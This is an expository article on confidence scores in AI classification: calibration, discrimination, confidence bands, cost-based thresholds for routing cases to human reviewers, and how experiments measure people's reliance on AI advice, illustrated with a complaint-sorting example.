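# Confidence bands in AI classification and routing, and how users respond to them

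## What confidence scores, bands and routing are

Many AI systems assign documents, images or records to categories. Most can also give each result a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely the result is to be correct. Organisations show these scores to the people who work with the system, either as a percentage or as a word such as "high", "medium" or "low". They also use the scores to decide which cases the system may settle alone and which a person should review.

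A company that receives a few thousand complaints a day might use a system that reads each one and picks a queue for it, such as billing, delivery, faulty goods or suspected fraud. The system picks "billing" for a message about a double charge with a confidence of 0.97, so the message goes straight to the billing team. It picks "delivery" for a letter about a late parcel, a broken lamp and a missing refund with a confidence of 0.48, so a clerk reads the letter and chooses the queue.

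A confidence score applies to a single classification, whereas accuracy is measured across the whole system. If 70 of every 100 complaints reach the right queue, accuracy is 70%, however difficult any one complaint is. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between overall performance and the uncertainty of a single task.

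The score also refers to the answer the system gave, which is easy to forget in a yes/no task. Suppose a separate model only decides whether a complaint involves fraud, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. It then answers "no" with a confidence of 0.9. If p is the probability of "yes" and the model picks the likelier answer, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5. With four queues, the winning score can be as low as 0.25.

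### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its share of correct results. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) uses the standard example of a score of 0.8, which is calibrated if the chosen class is right in 80% of the cases that receive it. To check this, the company would gather complaints with roughly the same score, have staff establish the right queue for each, and count how often the system chose it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) illustrates both kinds of miscalibration. If only 40% of the answers with a stated confidence of 50% are right, the system is overconfident at that level. If 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 60% are right, it is underconfident at that level. The same system can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

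Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores separate correct results from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for that reason, since language models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still put the answers in a useful order.

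The table shows three imaginary systems. Each sorts 1,000 complaints and gets 700 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUC | Help in choosing what to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every complaint | Yes | 0.50 | None |
| 0.99 for the 700 right results, 0.90 for the 300 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | Complete, once someone finds the cut-off |
| 0.90 for 500 complaints (450 right), 0.50 for the other 500 (250 right) | Yes | 0.74 | Partial |

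The system that always answers 0.70 is giving the base rate, here the overall share of correct results. Its scores are calibrated, but they can't be used to pick out the complaints that need a second look. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) makes the general point that calibration lets a reader interpret the probabilities but may not be enough for a decision when they are too uniform. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes the reverse case in medicine, where a model ranks patients correctly by risk but overstates the probability of disease throughout. It also cites a review in which 63% of models came with a figure for discrimination and only 36% with one for calibration.

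Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With a sample of complaints whose right queue is known, the company could recalibrate the system that gives scores of 0.99 and 0.90 by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0, and its scores would then be flawless. Recalibrating the system that always gives 0.70 would only replace that score with another constant. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general rule that a method that rescales a single score and preserves the order cannot add discrimination that the model lacks.

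"Calibrated" has several definitions, some stricter than others. The most common, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, covers only the confidence in the answer given. A stricter one requires the whole set of probabilities (billing 0.6, delivery 0.3 and so on) to be right. Li and colleagues use a looser test in their experiments, calling an AI well-calibrated when its average confidence equals its accuracy (both 70%). This suits their purpose of raising or lowering the general level of confidence. But a system would also pass if it gave 0.61 confidence to each of its 700 right results and 0.91 to each of its 300 wrong ones, even though it would rank every wrong result above every right one.

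All these definitions concern sets of cases. A particular letter either belongs in the billing queue or does not, and neither outcome can show whether a score of 0.8 for that letter was correct. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) states that data can reveal averages over sufficiently large groups but not individual probabilities, and that a mismatch in such an average does prove a model wrong.

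Whether a system is calibrated can depend on which group of cases is checked. Suppose a system gives 1,000 complaints a score of 0.8 and gets 800 of them right. It gets 540 of the 600 web forms right (90%) and 260 of the 400 scanned letters (65%). The system is calibrated overall, but underconfident on the forms and overconfident on the letters. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

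Two papers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses it to argue against applying risk scores to individuals. The paper argues that calibration within a group establishes what the scores mean for that group on average, and that anyone who knew the right reference class for each person would not need calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem, since a user can choose a method that guarantees calibration on the sets of interest. A complaints office can follow this advice if someone has thought to check the scanned letters separately.

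### Bands, thresholds and routing

A confidence band is a range of scores that share one label or one action. For example, a company might label scores of 0.90 and above "high", scores from 0.60 to just below 0.90 "medium", and lower scores "low". The scores where the bands meet, 0.60 and 0.90, are the thresholds. Replacing an exact score with its band is called coarsening, and it discards differences within a band, such as the difference between 0.91 and 0.99.

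Routing means using the score to decide who or what handles a case. A high-confidence complaint might go to its queue automatically, and a medium-confidence one to a clerk with the suggested queue filled in. A low-confidence one might go to a clerk with no suggestion, or to a larger and slower model. The bands used for display can differ from those used for routing, and the right thresholds depend on how serious mistakes are and how much work reviews take.

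*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measures routing by the share of cases that the system clears automatically, the accuracy among those, the share of errors that go to review and the share that escape it. The system in the last row of the table, with a threshold at 0.90, clears 500 of the 1,000 complaints, and 90% of those are right. Of its 300 errors, 250 reach a clerk and 50 escape. The clerk may still approve an error that reaches review.

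A confidence band is easy to confuse with a risk band, which groups cases by the probability of some event. For the fraud model, a probability of 0.97 means high risk and 0.03 means low risk, but confidence is high in both cases. At 0.50, the risk is moderate and confidence is at its lowest. Someone who sees only "high" beside a case cannot tell whether it refers to risk or confidence. Confusing the two can also lead to cases being routed wrongly. If a complaint has a 0.1 probability of fraud, the model outputs "no" with a confidence of 0.9, which is enough for automatic handling under the thresholds above. But the company may well want a person to read every complaint with a one-in-ten chance of fraud.

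Statisticians use "confidence band" differently, to mean the shaded region around an estimated curve. The band is constructed so that, over repeated samples, it would contain the whole true curve with a chosen frequency, often 95%. It shows uncertainty about where the curve lies and does not label individual cases.

Confidence labels such as "high" and "medium" have no agreed meaning. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) treated a confidence of 75% as high, while Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) treated it as medium. Fregosi and colleagues take this as a reason to show words instead of percentages, as they did in their own experiment, because people may interpret the same percentage differently. But the discrepancy is at least as good a reason to worry about words, because two systems that both display "high"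 may use different thresholds, and a user who moves from one to the other cannot tell unless the display gives the range.

### Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

A clerk's opinion of the system is distinct from how the clerk uses its suggestions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. In its example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. The two are somewhat related. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice. That accounts for about 18% of the variation, so questionnaires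 are a weak substitute for observing behaviour.

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. To observe them, most experiments record the participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. This design comes from research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor framework (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this kind of procedure in 20. Each of the three recorded items can be right or wrong, and the experiments differ in which of the eight possible sequences they count.

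| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
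| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The narrow count comes from Schemmer and colleagues. If a clerk chooses "billing" and keeps it after the system also suggests "billing", nobody can tell whether the clerk relied on the system, so the narrow count excludes the case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for the same reason. The broad count includes them, so it counts a mistake as over-reliance even when the clerk had already made it alone. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used each count and two that used a third scheme, so over-reliance rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

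From the narrow count Schemmer and colleagues derive two ratios:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

Both ratios would equal 1 for a perfect judge of advice. Among their participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and received advice without explanations, the ratios were about 0.30 and 0.72. These participants rejected most of the bad advice that contradicted a right answer, but also most of the good advice that could have corrected a wrong one.

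Simpler measures don't take correctness into account. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far the person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a clerk first puts a refund at 100 euros, sees the system propose 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5.

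A high acceptance rate does not by itself show over-reliance or under-reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of ten yes/no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person accepts its advice seven times. If the person accepts exactly the seven right recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts the three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four decisions are correct. The acceptance rate is 70% in both cases. Knowing the AI's accuracy helps a little, because it sets a minimum for how often the person accepts wrong advice. Someone who accepts 95% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time must be accepting errors in at least 25% of all cases.

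Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that reliance should not be judged by outcomes. If a clerk has no idea where a complaint belongs, following a system that is right nine times in ten is a good decision, even in the case where the system is wrong. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and over-reliance as a higher probability than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would show. A person can then lose payoff in two ways, by following the AI too often or too seldom overall and by following it in the wrong cases. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies, but it requires an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker would have done, and most experiments report only outcomes.

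Workplaces usually provide less evidence than laboratories do. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first answer. The clerk, for example, opens the complaint with the suggested queue already on the screen, so the company's records show only whether the clerk accepted or overrode the suggestion. To find out how many of these decisions were mistakes, the company would have to establish the right queue for a sample of the complaints, preferably with staff who have not seen the suggestions.

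## Where to set bands and what to do in each

### The cost rule

Whether the complaint sorter should act alone on a case depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a review and the reviewers' own error rate. Let p be the probability that the suggested queue is right, E the cost of sending a complaint to the wrong queue, R the cost of a review, and h the share of reviewed complaints that clerks still get wrong. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If a clerk reviews the complaint, the company pays R for certain and an expected hE for the clerk's mistakes. Automatic action is therefore cheaper when

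(1 − p)E < R + hE, or equivalently p > 1 − h − R/E.

Suppose that a misrouted complaint costs 20 euros, a review costs 2 euros and clerks get 3% of complaints wrong. Including the clerks' errors, a review then costs an average of 2 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.60 euros. Automatic routing costs the same when its probability of being right is 1 − 0.03 − 2/20 = 0.87, so that is the threshold. Automatic routing costs an average of 1 euro at a probability of 0.95 and 4 euros at 0.80.

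The threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change:

| Situation | Error cost (E) | Review cost (R) | Reviewer error rate (h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint | 20 | 2 | 3% | 0.87 |
| Possible fraud | 200 | 2 | 3% | 0.96 |
| Backlog of reviews | 20 | 4 | 3% | 0.77 |
| Handwriting that clerks often misread | 20 | 2 | 30% | 0.60 |

With the fraud figures, the system may answer "no fraud" by itself only when the probability of fraud is below 4%, so the earlier complaint, with a 10% chance of fraud, goes to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the problem in the backlog row. When reviewers have limited capacity, each new case delays the others, so the cost of a review depends on the length of the queue. A company that keeps one threshold all year will send too many cases to review in busy weeks or too few in quiet ones.

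The rule is almost seventy years old. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents, and analysed it further in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow assigned a cost to a correct reading, an error and a "reject", which meant passing the character to a person or scanning it again. The machine should reject when its highest probability is below 1 − t, where

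t = (reject cost − correct cost) / (error cost − correct cost).

For the complaint sorter, a correct result costs nothing, an error costs 20 and a review costs 2.60 in total, so t is 0.13 and the threshold is again 0.87. Chow's 1957 paper also allowed a separate cost for each kind of confusion, because reading a 4 as a 9 may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk. The machine then calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and of rejecting, and chooses the option with the lowest.

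### What overconfidence costs

Chow's rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows them in practice, and that the result depends strongly on the quality of the estimates.

Suppose the sorter puts complaints in a "high" band with a stated confidence of 95% but is right on only 80% of them. The company expects automatic handling to cost 1 euro per complaint, but it actually costs 4 euros. Review would cost 2.60, so the company spends an extra 1,400 euros on every 1,000 complaints in the band. Underconfidence is expensive too. If the stated confidence is 80% and the system is right 95% of the time, clerks spend 2.60 euros on each complaint that the system could have handled for 1 euro. The company is more likely to discover underconfidence, because clerks will notice that the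 suggestion is nearly always right, while nobody routinely looks at the automatic cases.

The company can recalibrate the scores or move the threshold instead. If it wants a cutoff at 87% accuracy, and scores of 0.93 correspond to that accuracy, it can set the threshold at 0.93. But one threshold may not be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off between errors and rejects, and proposes a threshold for each class. The sorter might need 0.93 for "delivery" and 0.85 for "billing".

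### Thresholds without costs

Many organisations cannot put a price on a mistake, so they set a target error rate instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that has to decide when to hand control to the driver. Setting a target error rate in this way is called selective classification, a term that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* for any classifier that may decline to answer. They describe such a classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which is the error rate among those answers when each is simply right or wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves.

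The next table lists the points on the curve for an imaginary sorter that uses only five scores and gets 770 of 1,000 complaints right. Each row shows what happens if the company automates all complaints with that score or higher. The last column gives the expected cost, in euros, of automating one complaint with exactly that score.

| Score | Complaints | Right | Coverage | Risk | Cost per complaint at this score |
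|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 300 | 291 (97%) | 30% | 3.0% | 0.60 |
| 0.91 | 200 | 168 (84%) | 50% | 8.2% | 3.20 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 70% | 11.6% | 4.00 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 90% | 19.0% | 9.00 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100% | 23.0% | 11.80 |

Like the AUC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated system can have an excellent curve. Researchers often summarize it by the area under it, where lower is better. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) warns that declining more cases usually, but not always, lowers the risk. It doesn't when the wrong results are among those with the highest scores.

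*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to fix the highest acceptable risk and automate as much as possible within it. With a limit of 10%, the sorter would automate complaints scoring 0.91 or above. The other is to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise the risk. If clerks can review only 300 of the 1,000 complaints, the sorter must automate 700, at a risk of 11.6%.

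Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for the first approach that accounts for sampling error. It uses labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the risk, and searches for the threshold that gives the greatest coverage while keeping that bound below the target. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate when it answered every time. They set the threshold using about 5,000 labelled images, with a target risk of 1% and a 0.1% chance that the true risk would exceed the bound. On new images, the network answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones.

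### The trap of averages

A target for risk limits an average, whereas the cost rule applies to each case. The complaints office's t of 0.13 therefore doesn't mean that an average error rate of up to 13% is acceptable. If the office used it that way, the table shows that it could automate all scores down to 0.75, at a risk of 11.6%. The risk would be that low because about 600 of the results at 0.75 and above are correct. But each complaint with a score of 0.75 costs 4 euros to automate and 2.60 to review, so the last 200 complaints should go to a clerk.

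Chow's 1970 paper explains why this happens. A case exactly at the threshold has error probability t, and all the other accepted cases are less likely to be wrong. The average error rate under the best rule is therefore at most t, and usually well below it.

A wide band causes the same problem, even when the sorter is calibrated. Suppose a "high" band runs from 0.80 to 1.00, with complaints spread evenly across it. The average accuracy is 90%, so automating the whole band costs 2 euros per complaint, compared with 2.60 for review. But a complaint near 0.82 costs 3.60 to automate. If the company raises the boundary to 0.87 and sends the complaints below it to clerks, the cost of handling 1,000 complaints from the original band drops from 2,000 to 1,755 euros.

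### When reviewers are better at some cases than others

The cost rule used a single error rate for all reviewers and all cases, which is often unrealistic because cases that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose "learning to defer", in which a model takes account of the reviewer's likely performance on each case. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer has the same expected loss every time. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer than with a referral to the doctor.

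Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state the rule exactly in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors are equally serious and asking the expert is free, the system should defer when its highest probability is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that case. A fee for asking lowers the threshold. This is the cost rule with a separate h for each case, and it explains the last row of the first table. If clerks misread 30% of certain handwritten letters, the sorter should handle one of these letters by itself at a confidence of 0.70.

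One way to apply this is to train the classifier as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a simple classifier trained to fit both groups does badly on both. If the classifier is trained on the task and the decision to defer together, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

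Learning to defer requires more data than setting a threshold, because it also needs the expert's own decisions on cases whose true answer is known. Much of the evidence for it comes from simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found that deferring models improved accuracy or fairness even with the biased and inconsistent ones. Real clerks may behave differently once they know that they only receive difficult cases.

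### How many bands are worth having

A separate band is useful only if it leads to a different action, so one threshold is enough when there are two possible actions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1. The system should then answer whenever its confidence is above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the value is also above 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, the complaint sorter has no reason to separate 0.90 from 0.99 if both go straight to a queue, or 0.60 from 0.80 if a clerk gives both the same review.

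A middle band can meet that test. Suppose that clerks can also do a quick check, which costs 1 euro and catches 70% of the system's errors, and that they don't spoil any right answers. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 × (1 − p). Comparing the three options gives two thresholds:

| Probability of being right | Cheapest action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.93 | Automatic | At 0.97: 0.60 euros |
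| 0.73 to 0.93 | Quick check | At 0.87: 1.78 euros |
| Below 0.73 | Full review | 2.60 euros throughout |

For a complaint at the old threshold of 0.87, the middle band saves 0.82 euros. It also raises the boundary of the high band, because some complaints that were not worth a full review are worth a quick one. But if the quick check catches less than about 38% of errors, it is never the cheapest option and the middle band should be removed. A company that adds a "medium" band therefore needs to find out what share of errors its clerks catch there.

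The middle action can be to gather more information instead of a lighter review. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and the extra information to obtain for that expert, which carries a fee. For the sorter, this could mean retrieving the customer's order history before a clerk reads the letter. Any such step is worth taking when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee, a rule that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states for consulting an expert.

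A middle band that only informs is a harder case. The clerk sees "medium" or "low" but has the same instructions for both. One defence is that clerks will look more carefully at the "low" cases. If they do, the bands lead to different actions, but the clerks choose those actions and the company does not know what they are. The experiments on displayed confidence can show whether people respond this way.

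A better defence is that the clerk may have information the system lacks. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman argues that calibrated predictions are sufficient for good decisions only if the decision-maker has no other information. A clerk who remembers last week's call from the same customer has other information, and might decide differently at 0.60 than at 0.89.

That argument supports showing the exact score, though. Suppose what the clerk remembers of the call is three times as likely if the suggestion is wrong as if it is right. A suggestion scored at 0.60 then has a probability of 0.33, and the clerk should probably reject it. One scored just below 0.90 still has a probability of about 0.75. A clerk who sees only "medium", for a band from 0.60 to 0.90, can't tell the two apart. A band meant to inform, with no action attached, is therefore a poor compromise unless people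 understand the word much better than the number.

### Measuring calibration

All these thresholds require scores that can be converted into real probabilities. To check this, the company usually starts with a reliability diagram, grouping labelled cases by score and plotting each group's share of right results against its average score. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. For the sorter with five scores, the point for 0.91 lies below the diagonal because 84% of those results were right, and the point for 0.75 lies above it because 80% were right.

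Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. With the five scores as groups, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.038. On average, the stated confidence is wrong by 3.8 percentage points.

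Most systems produce a continuous range of scores, so the analyst has to divide them into bins, and the ECE depends on how this is done. Suppose the company uses its three display bands as bins, with thresholds at 0.60 and 0.90. The medium band now contains the scores 0.75 and 0.60. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 67.5%, because underconfidence at one score cancels overconfidence at the other. The ECE falls from 0.038 to 0.018 although the sorter has not changed.

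Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that such cancellation can hide calibration error but never add to it, so the binned scores never have a larger error than the original ones. They also measured the effect for a recalibrated network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

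However, more bins are not always better. Kumar and colleagues' proof concerns the true averages, and a small sample adds noise. If a perfectly calibrated system gives scores of 0.8 and each bin contains ten cases, the average gap between score and accuracy will be about 0.10 by chance alone. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that binned estimates can also be too high, and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. It generally finds less bias when bins hold the same number of cases than when they have the same width.

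The choice of bins matters especially for language models that state their confidence in words or round numbers, because most of their answers share a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared the two kinds of bins on identical answers and found ECE differences of up to 0.037. That is about as large as the sorter's entire error, so an ECE reported without its binning method is hard to interpret.

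### The Brier score and what banding discards

ECE does not reward discrimination. A sorter that gave every complaint a score of 0.77 would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

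Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the parts by comparing three sets of forecasts. For the sorter these are as follows:

| Forecast for each complaint | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The base rate, 0.77 every time | 0.177 |
| The sorter's own scores | 0.143 |
| The actual accuracy at each score (0.97, 0.84, 0.80, 0.55, 0.41) | 0.141 |

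Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the base rate, 0.177, and reflects how hard the task is. Resolution is the improvement from the base rate to the recalibrated scores, 0.036, and measures how well the sorter separates easy complaints from hard ones. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration. It is the difference between the sorter's own scores and the recalibrated ones, only 0.002, so the sorter has far more to gain from better discrimination than from recalibration. With real data, the last row tends to look too good because the recalibrated scores are tested on the same cases used to produce them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the calculation overstates what recalibration could achieve.

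The split also shows how much information is lost by grouping scores into bands. If the company replaces each score with the average score of its band, the sorter's Brier score rises from 0.143 to 0.150, and resolution falls from 0.036 to 0.028. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) gives the general formula for this loss and applies it to 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The loss was substantial with five or fewer equal bands. This was a practical question because the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was issuing its seasonal temperature probabilities in seven unequal bands.

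But losing resolution does not always cost money. Three quarters of the sorter's lost resolution comes from the medium band, where scores with accuracies of 80% and 55% now look the same. Clerks review all of these complaints anyway, so the routing does not suffer. The high band loses much less resolution, but it combines scores with accuracies of 97% and 84%. The company automates both groups when it should review the 84% group, and so pays 120 euros more than necessary for every 1,000 complaints received. A general calibration measure gives equal weight to errors at every score, but for routing, the accuracy of the cases just above the threshold matters most.

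### Checking each band and each group

A band can be calibrated overall but not for each kind of case, as with the web forms and scanned letters described earlier, and this can be expensive. Suppose that results with a score of 0.92 are right for 680 of 700 forms (97%) but only 240 of 300 letters (80%). They are right 92% of the time overall, but automating the letters costs 4 euros each, which is 420 euros more in total than reviewing them. The errors also fall mostly on customers who write by hand. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal error rates between groups among the risks of any system that divides work between models and people.

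The remedy is to recalibrate the letters separately or give them their own threshold. Having clerks read them all could cost more than using the sorter. If clerks misread 15% of the letters, a review costs 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5 euros, and the sorter is still cheaper. Similarly, Madras and colleagues argue that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. The company therefore has to check both the system and the clerks for each group. A group can also be a time period, since a sorter that is calibrated over the year may be overconfident in December, when late parcels and faulty gifts arrive together.

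Each check needs enough labelled cases. If the sorter is right on 190 of 200 complaints in a band, its measured accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. The company can then conclude that the band as a whole is above the threshold of 0.87, but it cannot confirm a stated confidence of exactly 95%. Measuring the accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 cases. If the sorter is right on 19 of 20, the interval is about 76% to 99%, which is too wide to tell whether to automate the band. Even three bands and two types of complaint require six checks, or 1,200 labelled cases at 200 each.

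Having few bands discards information but makes calibration feasible to verify. Kumar and colleagues show that if a system can output any value in a range, no finite set of bins can establish its true calibration error without further assumptions. If the system has a limited number of possible outputs, the company can check its calibration at each one. If the company calibrates by averaging the results at each output, the number of labelled cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

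The labelled cases must include complaints that the system routed automatically. In ordinary operation, the company learns the right queue only for complaints that clerks review, a limitation that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes in its model. Clerks review the uncertain cases, which are little help in judging the band that the system handles alone, so the company has to pay people to classify a random sample from that band. Two people should check each complaint, because if clerks are wrong 3% of the time, even a perfect sorter would appear only 97% accurate.

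## How far the confidence of current AI models can be believed

### Where a score comes from

The examples so far took the sorter's scores as given. A score can come from several sources, which differ in cost and in what access to the model they require.

A conventional classifier learns from complaints whose right queue is known. When a new complaint arrives, it computes a number called a logit for each queue. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If billing has a logit of 4, delivery 1 and the other two queues 0, billing gets a probability of 0.92, which is the confidence score.

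A language model can sort complaints without this training, from a prompt that describes the queues. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of the token "billing" can also serve as a score. This works only if the model's answers match the permitted labels. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models and nine datasets but measures calibration on only one dataset, which has a few short labels. On the other eight, the generated text too often differed from the labels' wording.

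Token probabilities can be used only if the provider discloses them. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through commercial interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them. Reasoning models have a further problem, because the steps they write before answering usually contain the conclusion already. The answer token then gets a probability close to 100%, whether or not the conclusion is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this inflated the answer probabilities of a reasoning model they had trained.

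Most users of reasoning models have to ask for a confidence in the prompt, usually as a number from 0 to 100. Any model can state a confidence this way, but the number is generated text, and models favour round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), models were asked to predict lifespans, and 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were rounded, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models.

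When a model rounds its confidence values, users have fewer thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

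The other source of confidence scores available to everyone is agreement among repeated answers. The company submits the same complaint several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and uses the share of answers that name the same queue as the score. Four answers cost about four times as much as one and can produce only a few different scores.

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial "decision model". It returns only a probability for each permitted label and costs a small fraction of what a large language model does. Several competitors followed within days.

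Testing one source of a model's confidence reveals little about how reliable another is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

### Measurements of present models

AI's reputation for overconfidence goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which showed that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. Early chat models fitted the pattern. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that these models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%. Current models differ too much from one another for any such generalisation.

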